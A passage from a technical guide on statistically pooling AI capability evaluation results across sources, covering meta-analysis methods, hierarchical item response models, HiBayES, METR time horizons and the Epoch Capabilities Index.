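The pooled step is 0.69, which doubles the odds of success, but its 95% interval is −0.14 to 1.51, which ranges from a 13% fall in the odds to a 4.5-fold rise. The two sources together therefore don't establish that C is better than B. A third source of Y's size with the same step would be just enough to establish it, with an interval of 0.07 to 1.31. These figures treat the results of B and C as unpaired because the analyst has only totals.

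A mistake in one source's standard error also distorts the average. If Y had run each task ten times and an analyst counted the 400 runs as separate tasks, Y's share of the weight would rise from 74% to 97%.

Statisticians call this calculation the common-effect model. It assumes that the true step is the same in every source and that the estimates differ only by chance.

### Why steps can be pooled but levels cannot

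Averaging the levels (the scores themselves) is unsafe even with precision weights. In log-odds, the weighted average of X and Y is −1.10 for A, −0.89 for B, −0.23 for C and 0.20 for D. The apparent progress is 0.21 from A to B, 0.65 from B to C and 0.43 from C to D, although every step within X and Y is between 0.6 and 0.8. The changing mix of easy and hard tasks causes this, as it did with the plain percentages.

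Steps avoid the problem because subtracting one score from another within a source cancels that source's difficulty. The cancellation is exact if an AI model's log-odds equal its ability plus the source's offset. On another scale, the same data may look inconsistent. For example, two sources with identical log-odds steps of 0.69 could report gains of 17 and 5 percentage points if their earlier scores were 50% and 90%.

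DerSimonian and Laird (1986), whose *Meta-Analysis in Clinical Trials* is the source of the most widely used pooling method, thought that a wrong choice of scale would rarely create false differences between trials. They suggested analysing the data on both scales when baseline rates vary widely or lie close to zero or one, as they often do for dangerous capability scores. X and Y are similar on both scales, with gains of 17 and 15 points and steps of 0.67 and 0.69.

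Researchers can also check whether pooling has created a false pattern by repeating the analysis within each benchmark. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), the rate at which AI models reproduced their correct answers rose with their single-attempt success rate. The benchmarks had different success rates, but separate fits for 20 combinations of AI model and benchmark all had a positive slope, so differences between benchmarks did not create the pattern.

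### Linking AI models in a chain

No source tested both A and D, but they can be compared indirectly through B and C. Medical researchers make such comparisons with network meta-analysis. If one trial compares treatment X with treatment Y, and another compares Y with Z, the researchers add the two differences to compare X with Z.

The gain from A to D can be estimated through B by adding the change from A to B in X to the change from B to D in Y. This gives 0.76 + 1.30 = 2.06, with a standard error of 1.01. The same calculation through C gives 1.44 + 0.61, or 2.04 after rounding, with a standard error of 1.00. Both estimates use A's score in X and D's score in Y, so averaging them does not halve the variance. A fit with one ability for each AI model and one offset for each source combines them correctly and gives a gain of 2.05, with a standard error of 0.88 and an interval of 0.32 to 3.78.

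The chain therefore shows clear progress from A to D, at an average of 0.68 per step, although no single step differs significantly from zero. Adding up the variances of the three steps would give a standard error of 1.08, which is too large because neighbouring steps share an AI model. A lucky score for B raises the step from A to B and lowers the step from B to C.

The close agreement between the routes is weak evidence, because the difference between them has a standard error of 0.96 and only a difference of at least about 1.9 would have been significant. A chained estimate also depends heavily on the part with the least data. A's 12 results in X account for 57% of the variance of the total gain, the join between the two sources for 30%, and D's score for 13%. Running A on Y's tasks would help more than testing more AI models in both sources, which would reduce only the variance from the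 join.

If X had tested only A and B, and Y only C and D, the two sources would have no AI model in common. B scored 42% in X and C scored 40% in Y, so a direct comparison would make C look slightly worse, with a step of −0.07. An analyst could not tell from the data alone whether Y's task set was harder or C was weaker. The analyst could assume that the sources' offsets come from a common distribution with a standard deviation of, say, 0.5. The interval for the step would then be −1.98 to 1.84, still centred on the misleading −0.07.

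Medical statisticians disagree about a milder use of the same assumption. In *A comparison of seven random-effects models for meta-analyses*, Jackson, Law and colleagues (2018) expect some readers to object on principle to models that draw information from comparisons between trials. The resulting bias was only about 0.02 in log-odds in a simulation they designed to expose it. But each of their trials contained both treatments, so comparing trials added very little information. When two sources share no AI model, the comparison between sources is the only evidence. Rerunning one older AI model in both sources is much better than relying on any assumption about offsets.

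### Allowing the true step to differ between sources

A new AI model may improve more on web attacks than on reverse engineering, or benefit more from one source's tools. The true step then differs between sources, and a common-effect interval is too narrow. The differences behind an average can be large. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, the pooled slope for one AI model on maths was 1.14, but the separate slopes for the three competitions were 1.92, 3.46 and −0.14.

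The random-effects model of DerSimonian and Laird divides each observed step into an average step, the source's real departure from that average, and chance error. The variance of the real departures is the between-source variance, τ². To estimate it, the analyst measures how far the steps scatter around their common-effect average:

Q = sum of w × (step − average)², with w = 1 / variance

With k sources and no real differences, Q would be about k − 1. Any excess becomes the estimate:

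τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (sum of w − sum of w² / sum of w), or zero if this is negative

Each source then gets a weight of 1 / (variance + τ²). This reduces the relative weight of large sources, because adding tasks lowers a source's own variance but not τ², the variance between sources.

X and Y are too few to illustrate the method, so this example uses five hypothetical sources of about Y's size. They estimate the step from B to C as −0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 1.3 and 1.5, each with a standard error of 0.5. The average is 0.7 and Q is 8, twice the 4 expected from chance alone. The estimate of τ² is (8 − 4)/(20 − 4), or 0.25, so the true steps have an estimated standard deviation of 0.5. The pooled interval widens from 0.26–1.14 under the common-effect model to 0.08–1.32 under the random-effects model.

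*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses this method to combine the effects of fine-tuning changes across several AI models. It pools the difference between each fine-tuned model and its control, which removes differences in the models' starting levels. In that paper τ² describes variation between AI models, while in a pooled series it describes variation between sources.

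### How little a few sources reveal about their differences

The estimate of τ² is very uncertain. If the true steps follow a normal curve, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation in the five-source example runs from 0 to 2.0. With the same observed scatter, it would run from 0 to 4.4 for three sources and from 0.2 to 0.9 for 20 sources.

For the step from B to C in X and Y, the estimate of τ² is zero, so the random-effects result equals the common-effect one. The zero estimate is almost no evidence that the true steps are identical, because with two sources of these sizes it would occur 68% of the time if they were identical and 58% of the time if they varied with a standard deviation of 0.5.

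DerSimonian and Laird's interval treats the estimated τ² as if it were exactly right. The Hartung-Knapp adjustment, which statisticians developed around 2000, keeps the same pooled step but takes its standard error from the observed scatter:

standard error = √(sum of w × (step − pooled step)² / ((k − 1) × sum of w))

Here w is the random-effects weight. The adjustment also replaces 1.96 with the larger multiplier from the t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For the five sources, the standard error stays at 0.32 but the multiplier is 2.78. The interval becomes −0.18 to 1.58, so the average step no longer differs significantly from zero.

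In *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward* (2014), IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm compared the two methods in simulations where the true average effect was zero. They generated 10,000 meta-analyses for each scenario and counted the false alarms, meaning results that were significant at the 5% level. The table gives the range of false alarm rates for continuous outcomes when real differences between trials made up 25% to 90% of the variation in their results. The ranges cover equal-sized trials and mixtures in which some trials were ten times larger than others.

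| Number of trials | DerSimonian-Laird | Hartung-Knapp |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% to 31% | 5% to 9% |
| 3 | 6% to 22% | 5% to 11% |
| 5 | 6% to 15% | 5% to 10% |
| 10 | 6% to 10% | 5% to 9% |
| 20 | 6% to 8% | 5% to 7% |

The choice of method also matters in real reviews. IntHout and colleagues reanalysed 689 meta-analyses from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Of the 315 results that were significant with the older method, 79 were not significant with the adjustment. Among meta-analyses of at most five trials with very unequal sizes, 27 of 50 significant results lost significance. Pools of AI tests usually resemble this group, because they have few sources and their task sets range from a handful of tasks to hundreds. *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, a 2026 tutorial, recommends the adjustment as the primary method, especially when the true effects differ between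 studies.

The adjustment can fail badly when the results happen to agree. The steps in X and Y differ by only 0.02, although the difference has a standard error of 0.96. Such close agreement is luck, but the adjustment treats it as precision and gives an interval of 0.58 to 0.80. The unadjusted interval, −0.14 to 1.51, is far more believable.

*Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification* (Röver, Knapp and Friede, 2015) examines a correction that never lets the adjusted standard error fall below the conventional one. For X and Y, this gives an interval of −4.65 to 6.02, because the multiplier for two sources is 12.7. *The Hartung-Knapp modification for random-effects meta-analysis* (Jackson, Law and colleagues, 2017) describes the unmodified adjustment as a suitable replacement for the conventional method but advises analysts to report the conventional results as well. A European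 review of infant feeding, *Appropriate age range for introduction of complementary feeding into an infant's diet*, used the adjustment and ran sensitivity analyses because of this problem.

For two or three sources, a better approach is to try plausible values of τ² and show what each implies. If the true steps vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, the pooled step from B to C has an interval of −0.42 to 1.80. The reader can then see how much depends on an assumption that the data cannot check. (A Bayesian analysis does this more formally, with a prior for τ².)

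### Zero counts, biased weights and misleading transformations

The log-odds formula fails when a model scores zero or 100%. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the successes and failures of both AI models. If D had solved all eight tasks in source Z, its score would become 8.5 successes and 0.5 failures, and the step from C to D would be 2.38, with a standard error of 1.61. But 0.5 is a convention, and adding 1 instead would give a step of 1.79, while adding 0.1 would give 3.90.

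If both AI models fail every task, the correction produces a step of exactly zero, which is then counted as evidence of no progress, even though the tasks may have been too hard to detect any. Dropping such results avoids that mistake, but *Exact Inference for Random Effects Meta-Analyses for Small, Sparse Data* (Gronsbell, McCaw and colleagues, 2025) warns that removing studies and adding arbitrary corrections can both undermine the statistics. It proposes a method based on exact probabilities for small meta-analyses of rare events.

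Even when no count is zero, the weights depend on the results. The variance, 1/successes + 1/failures, is smallest for a score of 50%. Suppose B solved 5 of 12 tasks and C's true success rate is 50%. If C solves six tasks, the step is 0.34. If C solves ten by chance, the step is 1.95, but its weight is 28% lower. Averaging over many such sources pulls the pooled step towards zero, since the largest estimates tend to get the smallest weights. In simulations by Jackson and colleagues (2018), the conventional method underestimated a true log odds ratio of 0.69 by about 0.06 when successes were very rare. DerSimonian and Laird recognised this problem in 1986 and suggested that variances based on pooled proportions might work better for small studies.

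An analyst who pools the success rates of one AI model, instead of steps, usually transforms them first. As *Arcsine-based transformations for meta-analysis of proportions* explains, raw proportions from small samples may be far from normally distributed. The Freeman-Tukey double arcsine transformation seems attractive because it accepts zeros and its variance hardly depends on the score. For k successes in n tasks it is:

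½ × (arcsin √(k / (n + 1)) + arcsin √((k + 1) / (n + 1)))

The formula for converting the pooled value back to a percentage contains the sample size n, but a pooled result has no single n. Software usually uses the harmonic mean of the sample sizes, which the smallest samples influence most.

*Seriously misleading results using inverse of Freeman-Tukey double arcsine transformation* (Schwarzer, Chemaitelly and colleagues, 2019) describes how the double arcsine method failed on five studies of hepatitis C in Nepal. The studies had between 29 and more than 200,000 participants, and the harmonic mean of their sample sizes was 85. Common-effect analyses by three other methods put the infection rate at about 1.95 per 1,000 people. The double arcsine method gave exactly 0, with an interval of 0 to 0, below the result of every individual study.

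The software returned zero because the pooled transformed value, 0.044, was lower than any possible value for n = 85. Even zero infections has a transformed value of 0.054 at that sample size. Pooling a 12-task set with the 869 challenges of ExploitGym would cause a similar problem. The harmonic mean of the sample sizes would be 24, and any pooled success rate below about 1% would become zero.

For the same five studies, the ordinary log-odds method gave a random-effects estimate of 4.27 per 1,000, more than double the 1.95 from a method that used the exact distribution of the counts. The log-odds method's normal approximation made the intervals too narrow for two small studies with one infection each. Their results therefore appeared to conflict with those of the large studies, and this apparent conflict inflated τ² and gave the small studies more weight.

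### Modelling the counts directly

A binomial mixed model is a more exact alternative. It treats the number of tasks solved as a binomial count. Each source has a baseline log-odds of success, plus a step that is added for the newer AI model. In this model, the steps follow a normal distribution across sources. A perfect score needs no correction, because its probability can be calculated directly from the binomial distribution.

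*Random effects meta-analysis of event outcome* (Stijnen, Hamza and Özdemir, 2010) describes a version that also removes the baseline. In source X, B and C had 12 successes between them. Given that total, the probability that seven were C's depends on the step but not on how hard the tasks were.

The documentation of metafor, a statistics package, reproduces an example from *Stijnen et al. (2010)*. The data come from 18 trials of treated catheters, six of which had no infections in the treated group. The conventional method, with its 0.5 corrections, estimated that the treatment multiplied the odds of infection by 0.38, while the exact version estimated 0.26. The estimate of τ² changed much more, from 0.04 to 0.69, so the conventional method missed nearly all the variation between trials that the exact version detected.

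These methods have not consistently outperformed the conventional method in simulations. Jackson and colleagues compared it with six binomial models on 30,000 simulated meta-analyses, most of them with ten trials. In one binomial model, only the treated group's log-odds varied at random around the baseline. In a typical setting, this model estimated τ² at 0.006 when the true value was 0.024, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect 88% of the time. A small change to the model, splitting the variation equally between the two groups, raised the estimate to 0.020 and the coverage to 92.5%. Jackson and colleagues concluded that analysts should consider binomial models more often, but that the conventional method remained useful unless events were very rare or the trials differed extremely.

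Bakbergenuly and Kulinskaya (2018) tested 880 combinations of conditions in *Meta-analysis of binary outcomes via generalized linear mixed models* and reached a less favourable conclusion. The exact version estimated τ² better in small trials with rare events, but its intervals for the average effect were too narrow. In some conditions the software found a solution for only about 40% of the data sets. The software's default settings gave a log odds ratio of 35.7 for one data set, while nearly every other method gave about 1.55. No method performed well with three trials.

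Their smallest trials had 50 patients per group, more than the number of tasks in X, Y or Z, so neither side has much evidence that its view holds for sets of eight or twelve tasks. A binomial model is worth fitting when a pool contains zero or perfect scores, provided that the analyst compares it with a simpler method and distrusts the results if the two disagree widely. The binomial model adds little when scores are in the middle of the scale, as in X and Y.

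### Predicting the step in a new source

A forecast often concerns tasks that no current source contains, so the average step across existing sources is not enough. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, illustrate this with a set of eight real trials with no detectable differences in effect and a set of 80 imaginary trials with widely varying effects. Both sets gave the same average and the same standard error, because the larger number of trials in the second set offset the greater variation. A reader who saw only the average would not know that the effect in a new trial was harder to predict from the second set.

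They proposed reporting a prediction interval, which describes the true effect in a new study similar to those in the pool:

pooled step ± t × √(τ² + standard error²)

The multiplier t comes from the t-distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, so the method needs at least three sources. The table compares this method's interval with the others for the five-source example.

| Method | What the interval describes | 95% interval |
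|---|---|---|
| Common-effect | A single step shared by all sources | 0.26 to 1.14 |
| DerSimonian-Laird | The average step | 0.08 to 1.32 |
| Hartung-Knapp | The average step | −0.18 to 1.58 |
| Prediction interval | The true step in a new source | −1.18 to 2.58 |

The prediction interval includes both a sizeable decline and a very large improvement. An observed result from a new 40-task source would vary even more, because it would also include its own chance error.

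Part of this width comes from the small number of sources and would shrink with more of them, but the part due to τ² would remain. Higgins and colleagues analysed 14 studies that compared people with and without eating disorders on a test of mental flexibility. They obtained a confidence interval of 0.19 to 0.53 for the average difference and a prediction interval of −0.01 to 0.74. The average was clearly above zero, but a new study could still find almost no difference.

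Prediction intervals rest on strong assumptions. *When should meta-analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* notes that the formula assumes normally distributed effects and that its multiplier is an ad hoc allowance for the uncertainty in τ². *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* urges caution about these intervals even when their average coverage is approximately right.

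### Whether to pool at all

The strongest objection to pooling is that the sources may measure different things. Suppose that, of the five sources, the two with steps of 1.3 and 1.5 test cyberattack capability and the two with steps of −0.1 and 0.1 test biology. The average of 0.7 then describes neither field and depends mostly on how many sources each field happens to have. It would mislead someone responsible for biological security. Higgins and colleagues rule out meta-analysis when the effects are different and unrelated.

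When there are enough sources to reveal disagreement, pooling can make it visible through a wide prediction interval. An analyst who refuses to pool still has to summarise the evidence, and readers may make an informal average with no interval. But a typical AI series has too few sources for the prediction interval to help. Z counts any success in five runs, while Y makes a single run, and the step from C to D is 1.44 for Z and 0.61 for Y. Yet Q is only 0.37, so the estimate of τ² is zero. The random-effects model gives a step of 0.70 with an interval of −0.14 to 1.53, and with two sources there is no prediction interval.

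Higgins and colleagues also distinguish real diversity from bias. In AI tests, τ² includes both real differences between kinds of task and the effects of token limits, refusals and scoring rules. A forecast of what attackers could do should include only the task differences, but totals alone rarely let an analyst separate the two. If all the sources share a flaw, such as a low token limit, their steps may agree closely, and the prediction interval will then be narrow but centred on the wrong value.

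Selective publication creates a similar problem. Random-effects weights give small sources more influence, so the pooled result is distorted if small tests are published mainly when they find something striking. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) shows how hard this is to detect. A regression test suggested that smaller studies had different results from larger ones (p = 0.018), but a check for missing studies found none. One small study had an unusually large effect, probably because its AI model personalised its messages. A more reassuring check left out each study in turn, which hardly changed the pooled result.

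Pooling is therefore easiest to defend when the sources cover one field and score single runs under similar limits. When the results cover both cyberattack and biology, a separate step for each field is more useful than any average. If only two or three comparable sources exist, each source's step should appear beside the pooled one, because no formula can determine how much the sources differ from so few results.

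## Statistical models that fit all tasks, AI models and sources together

Meta-analysis starts from one estimate per source. If the sources publish results for each task, an analyst can instead fit a single hierarchical statistical model to every attempt. This model accounts for task difficulty, related tasks, repeated runs and differences between sources, and it places all the AI models on one scale.

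### Building the model term by term

The starting point is item response theory, which researchers developed for exams so that they could compare students who had sat different papers. Its simplest version is the Rasch model:

log-odds of success = ability − difficulty

Each AI model has an ability and each task has a difficulty, both measured in log-odds. If the two are equal, the AI model has a 50% chance of success.

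Two more terms cover related tasks and differences in set-up:

log-odds of success = ability − difficulty + family effect + source effect

The family effect makes all the tasks in a family easier or harder together. The source effect covers anything that makes one source's set-up more helpful than another's, such as a larger token budget. Suppose an AI model with ability 0.3 attempts a task of difficulty 1.0 from a family with an effect of 0.4. With a source effect of 0.5, the log-odds of success are 0.2 and the chance of success is 55%. With a source effect of −0.3, the log-odds are −0.6 and the chance is 35%.

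Estimating each task's difficulty separately would fail in small sets. Source X has only three results per task, and a task that A, B and C all failed would get an infinite difficulty estimate. A hierarchical model avoids this by assuming that difficulties come from a normal distribution and estimating its spread from the data. It treats family and source effects the same way.

If a source's set-up may help some AI models more than others, the analyst adds a term for each combination of AI model and source. The spread of these terms determines the between-source variance of the steps, known as τ² in meta-analysis. A beta-binomial distribution can then account for repeated runs at one task agreeing more often than independent runs would. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) uses a similar hierarchy of scenarios, instances and samples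 to separate run noise from differences between tasks.

Ability steps are usually larger than the steps calculated from total scores. If all tasks are equally hard, an ability gain of 1 raises a 50% score to 73%. If task difficulties have a standard deviation of 2, the same gain raises the score only to 65%, a log-odds step of 0.61, because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for the gain to matter. Two sources can therefore report different steps for the same ability gain because one has a wider range of task difficulties, and a meta-analysis of total scores would count this as a real disagreement.

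### What the data must contain

The full statistical model needs one row of data per attempt, listing the AI model, task, task family, source and outcome. Totals are only enough to fit a reduced version with one difficulty parameter per source.

The sources also have to be linked by shared tasks or AI models. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the analyst must fix a zero point. Two sources with no tasks or AI models in common each have their own arbitrary zero, so any estimate of the distance between the two zeros comes from the assumed distribution of source effects.

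A shared AI model is a safer way to link sources than shared tasks. Shared tasks work only if the sources run them under equally helpful conditions, since otherwise a stronger AI model can't be distinguished from a more generous token limit. A few shared tasks also give a weak link. If two AI models each solve about half of six shared tasks, the estimated difference between them has a standard error of about 1.15 in log-odds, much larger than any step in X or Y.

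### Partial pooling

Estimating the spread between sources lets the model decide how far to trust each one. A noisy source moves most of the way towards the common average, while a precise source mostly keeps its own result:

weight = between-source variance / (between-source variance + squared standard error)

estimated step = common step + weight × (observed step − common step)

Source Z's step from C to D is 1.44, with a squared standard error of 1.68 (setting aside its best-of-five rule). If the common step is 0.7 and the between-source variance is 0.1, Z's own result gets a weight of 0.1/1.78, or 6%, and the estimate for Z is about 0.74. Source Y has 40 tasks and a squared standard error of 0.21, so its own result gets a weight of 33% and its estimate moves from 0.61 to 0.67.

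| Between-source variance | Y's step (observed 0.61) | Z's step (observed 1.44) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

With a variance of 0.1, the standard error of Z's step falls from 1.29 to 0.31. Nearly all of that precision comes from the assumed common step and variance. An analyst who averaged the adjusted steps as if they were separate measurements would count the same information several times.

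A full model could include Z's best-of-five rule, but the analyst would have to assume a value for the correlation between runs, because it can't be estimated from this data set.

### HiBayES and the evidence for it

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) brought this approach into testing at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) with *HiBayES*, a software package for fitting hierarchical Bayesian models to test results. It uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws thousands of sets of parameter values in proportion to how plausible they are given the data and the priors. An interval for any quantity, including a gap between two AI models, can be calculated directly from these draws. According to AISI's web page, the package works on logs from Inspect, the test platform METR moved to.

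In one demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated its success rates at 47% (44% to 49%) and 84% (83% to 85%). Pooling all the answers gives an overall rate of about 78%, because there are about five times as many reasoning questions, while HiBayES put the overall rate midway between the two fields. This midpoint, which Luettgau and colleagues regard as what one would intuitively expect, reflects a decision to give the fields equal importance. An analyst could do the same by averaging the two rates.

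Another demonstration compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks of 257 to 3,498 questions. On DS-1000, a set of 1,000 data-science problems, the intervals for the two AI models were 34% to 40% and 47% to 53%. The hierarchical model gave the same differences as ordinary t-tests, as expected, because partial pooling hardly changes estimates based on so much data.

The third used GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, with 165 tasks, up to ten runs per task for each set-up, and 11,650 results in total. Most tasks were either solved on every run or failed on every run. A beta-binomial model fitted better than a binomial one on WAIC, a measure that estimates accuracy on new data by penalising flexible models. This supports using the beta-binomial for agentic tests. It gives weaker support to the claim that HiBayES is robust with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, because the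 true success rates were unknown and 165 tasks is a large set for dangerous capability testing.

Analysts should avoid one of the package's recommended rules, in which Luettgau and colleagues treat two AI models as equivalent if the narrower of their intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. For example, a score of 7 out of 12 has an interval of about 32% to 81%, which contains the interval of 40% to 69% for 22 out of 40. But the gap between the two underlying success rates could still be about 30 points in either direction. The draws already contain the distribution of this gap, so analysts should use that instead.

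*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compares hierarchical models with naive confidence intervals, a bootstrap of individual items, and a bootstrap of whole clusters. It uses question-answering benchmarks for two cases and an agentic benchmark for a third. The methods that ignored the structure of the data gave biased estimates that could make AI models look significantly different when they were not. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the structure, but its estimates shifted substantially as the amount of data changed. On the agentic benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of how much reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

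That fourfold figure measures the stability of the estimates, and adding a prior almost automatically makes estimates more stable. An estimate that ignored the data and always returned the prior would be perfectly stable. The better test is whether a fitted model predicts results it was not fitted to.

### A held-out test on METR's data

Nguyen and Fithian analyzed METR's 228 tasks, 79 task families and 26 AI models. Their main statistical model gives each AI model one ability value. A task's difficulty has three parts: a curve that depends on how long the task takes a person, an effect shared by its family, and an effect specific to the task. The curve can bend but cannot fall as human time increases. The family effects replace METR's 1/√m weights. The spreads of the family and task effects may differ between short and long tasks.

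The statistical model also gives a time horizon. For tasks that take humans a given time, the analyst averages the AI model's chance of success over the difficulties that such tasks tend to have. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which this average is 50%.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the predictions by dividing the families into five groups and predicting each group from a fit to the other four. Keeping families whole matters because a 3 by 3 crossword in the training data would make a 5 by 5 crossword too easy to predict. They used four scores, including the squared difference between the predicted chance and the outcome, and weighted the tasks in three ways, for 12 measures in total. Their baseline was a version of METR's method that gives all AI models the same slope, which had already beaten METR's original method on 11 of the 12 measures.

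The hierarchical model and a simpler model both beat the baseline on all 12. The simpler model added only the bent curve and used METR's weights instead of family effects, so much of the improvement seems to come from the curve. For most individual AI models, the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The gains were largest for AI models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

The curve is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Tasks in that range vary in difficulty, but how long they take humans hardly predicts which ones an AI model will find hard. A rise in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took much less improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. An analyst plotting time horizons could mistake a quick rise through the flat range for a burst of progress.

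Some of the new time horizons for AI models in this range fall outside METR's 95% intervals. Resampling tasks and runs can't reveal this kind of error, since every resampled fit relies on the same straight-line assumption.

The rescaled abilities almost exactly match METR's published time horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of ability on its tasks, even where its units of human time are misleading. The fit didn't use release dates, so the steady rise in the chart doesn't come from an assumption about time. All the data come from one source, however, so the study tests the task and family terms but not the pooling of sources.

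### How the Epoch Capabilities Index links benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Anthropic has adapted for its own tracking, does join many sources, but it uses total scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the original method. Each AI model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

log-odds of the expected score = α × (C − D)

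The slope reflects how widely the tasks in the benchmark vary in difficulty. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the index, compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. Going from a score of 20% to 80% takes about 13 index points on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and about 35 on WeirdML, which has a shallower slope.

AI models that have taken more than one benchmark link those benchmarks together. If several AI models have scores on both an easy test and a hard one, the statistical model can be used to estimate the difference in difficulty, and the scale can continue past the point where AI models reach the top score on the easy test. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably somewhat too high, because most AI models score near zero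 on them and such scores give little information about how hard a test is. Dangerous capability test sets that hardly any AI model can solve have the same weakness.

Epoch AI's original error bars showed how far a capability estimate had to move to make the fit 5% worse. The 5% was a convention, so those bars had no stated probability of containing the true value. Epoch AI now fits a Bayesian model and reports 90% credible intervals. For example, it estimates o1-mini's capability at 136.6, with an interval of 133.0 to 138.0. Epoch AI requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% for each AI model.

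These intervals include the scatter of scores around the fitted curves, which the statistical model estimates separately for each benchmark. The scatter combines error from the choice of tasks, variation between runs, differences in set-up, and AI models being unusually good or bad at a particular test. The statistical model treats all of this error as independent noise. If one developer's AI models are consistently strong at coding, or two benchmarks use related tasks, the errors are correlated and the intervals will tend to be too narrow.

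The fit doesn't directly use the number of tasks in a benchmark. It treats a perfect score on 12 tasks and a perfect score on 869 tasks both as 99.9%. The noise estimate can only partly make up for the difference, because it is itself estimated from the scatter of a limited number of scores. An analyst adapting the index to small sets of dangerous capability tasks should replace the percentages with counts of tasks solved, modelled as binomial.

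The two AI models that define the scale also have no error bars. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so every other interval describes a position relative to those two. If GPT-5 had lucky results, its score would still be 150 with no error bar, and later AI models would look closer to it than they should.

### When the priors decide the answer

With hundreds of AI models and dozens of benchmarks, the data outweigh most reasonable priors, but in a series built from three small sources, the choice of prior can strongly affect the result. For example, the true step from B to C may differ between X and Y, so the model needs a prior for the standard deviation of the true steps across sources. One option is a half-normal prior, which is the upper half of a normal curve centred on zero. If its scale is 0.1, the median standard deviation is 0.07 both before and after seeing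 the data. If its scale is 1, the median falls from 0.67 to 0.49. The data are only 1.8 times as likely under a standard deviation of 0 as under one of 1, so they can't settle which prior is better.

The choice of prior affects forecasts. If each of those final medians is the true value, the 95% range for the true step in a new source is −0.15 to 1.53 under the tight prior and −0.77 to 2.14 under the loose one.

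Several of the priors in HiBayES are tight. In the first two demonstrations, Luettgau and colleagues gave the spread between fields a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1, which implies a 95% probability that the spread is below 0.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's coding and reasoning rates differed by about 1.8 in log-odds. Thousands of answers were enough to outweigh the prior there, but small sets would not be. Suppose an AI model solved 3 of 12 tasks in one field and 9 of 12 in another. With a common average of 50% and a spread of 0.1, partial pooling would move the estimates from 25% and 75% to 49% and 51%.

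These priors contain a good deal of information about the spreads, and much of it looks wrong for small tests that cover different skills. Criticism of the priors as too weak therefore seems misplaced. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) call them non-informative and object that they leave out what an assessor knows.

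A prior predictive check, which Luettgau and colleagues recommend, would catch the problem. The analyst simulates results from the priors alone and checks whether they are plausible. If the simulated coding and reasoning scores never differ by more than a few points, the prior is too tight. A second check, as with τ² in a small meta-analysis, is to refit the model with several reasonable priors and publish all the results.

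Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues build that second check into the method by using imprecise probability, which starts from a set of priors and reports the range of results they produce. Their example is a coin that lands heads 3 times in 10. A beta prior with both parameters equal to 2 gives a posterior mean of 0.36 for the probability of heads. If each parameter can take any value from 1 to 3, the mean ranges from 0.29 to 0.43. The paper prints a narrower range, 0.31 to 0.38, which does not follow from its own formula.

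The same set of priors gives estimated success rates of 25% to 38% for AI model A's 3 successes out of 12 in source X, and 25% to 30% for B's 10 out of 40 in source Y. The width of each range shows how much the estimate depends on the prior, which is separate from the chance error in the data. In the full method, the assessor also sets ranges for how similar the success rates within a field are likely to be. The result depends on how wide a set of priors the assessor allows, and with very few sources the range may be too wide to support a decision. Such a range still seems preferable to a narrow interval based on a prior that nobody has checked.

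### One ability for several skills

If each AI model is given a single ability, one that is better than another at one task should be better at every task, apart from noise. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is not true and give examples. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised AI model may get a low index score despite being very capable in its own field. This is a serious flaw for dangerous capabilities, because the AI model that poses the danger could be a specialised biology model.

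In results that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues collected, GPT-4o had the highest score of four AI models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, at 91%. On RACE-H, another reading test, it scored 55% while the other three scored 82% to 86%. A statistical model that gives each AI model a single ability score cannot reproduce both results, whether the cause was a real weakness or a fault in the test set-up.

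Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that equal distances on the Epoch index need not be equal amounts of capability, because the modelling assumptions determine the intervals, much as they do for IQ. The log-odds scale of a Rasch model does have a concrete meaning, since a gain of 1 multiplies the odds of success on every task by 2.7. But this holds only to the extent that the model fits the data, and a gain of 1 may matter far more at one level of danger than at another.

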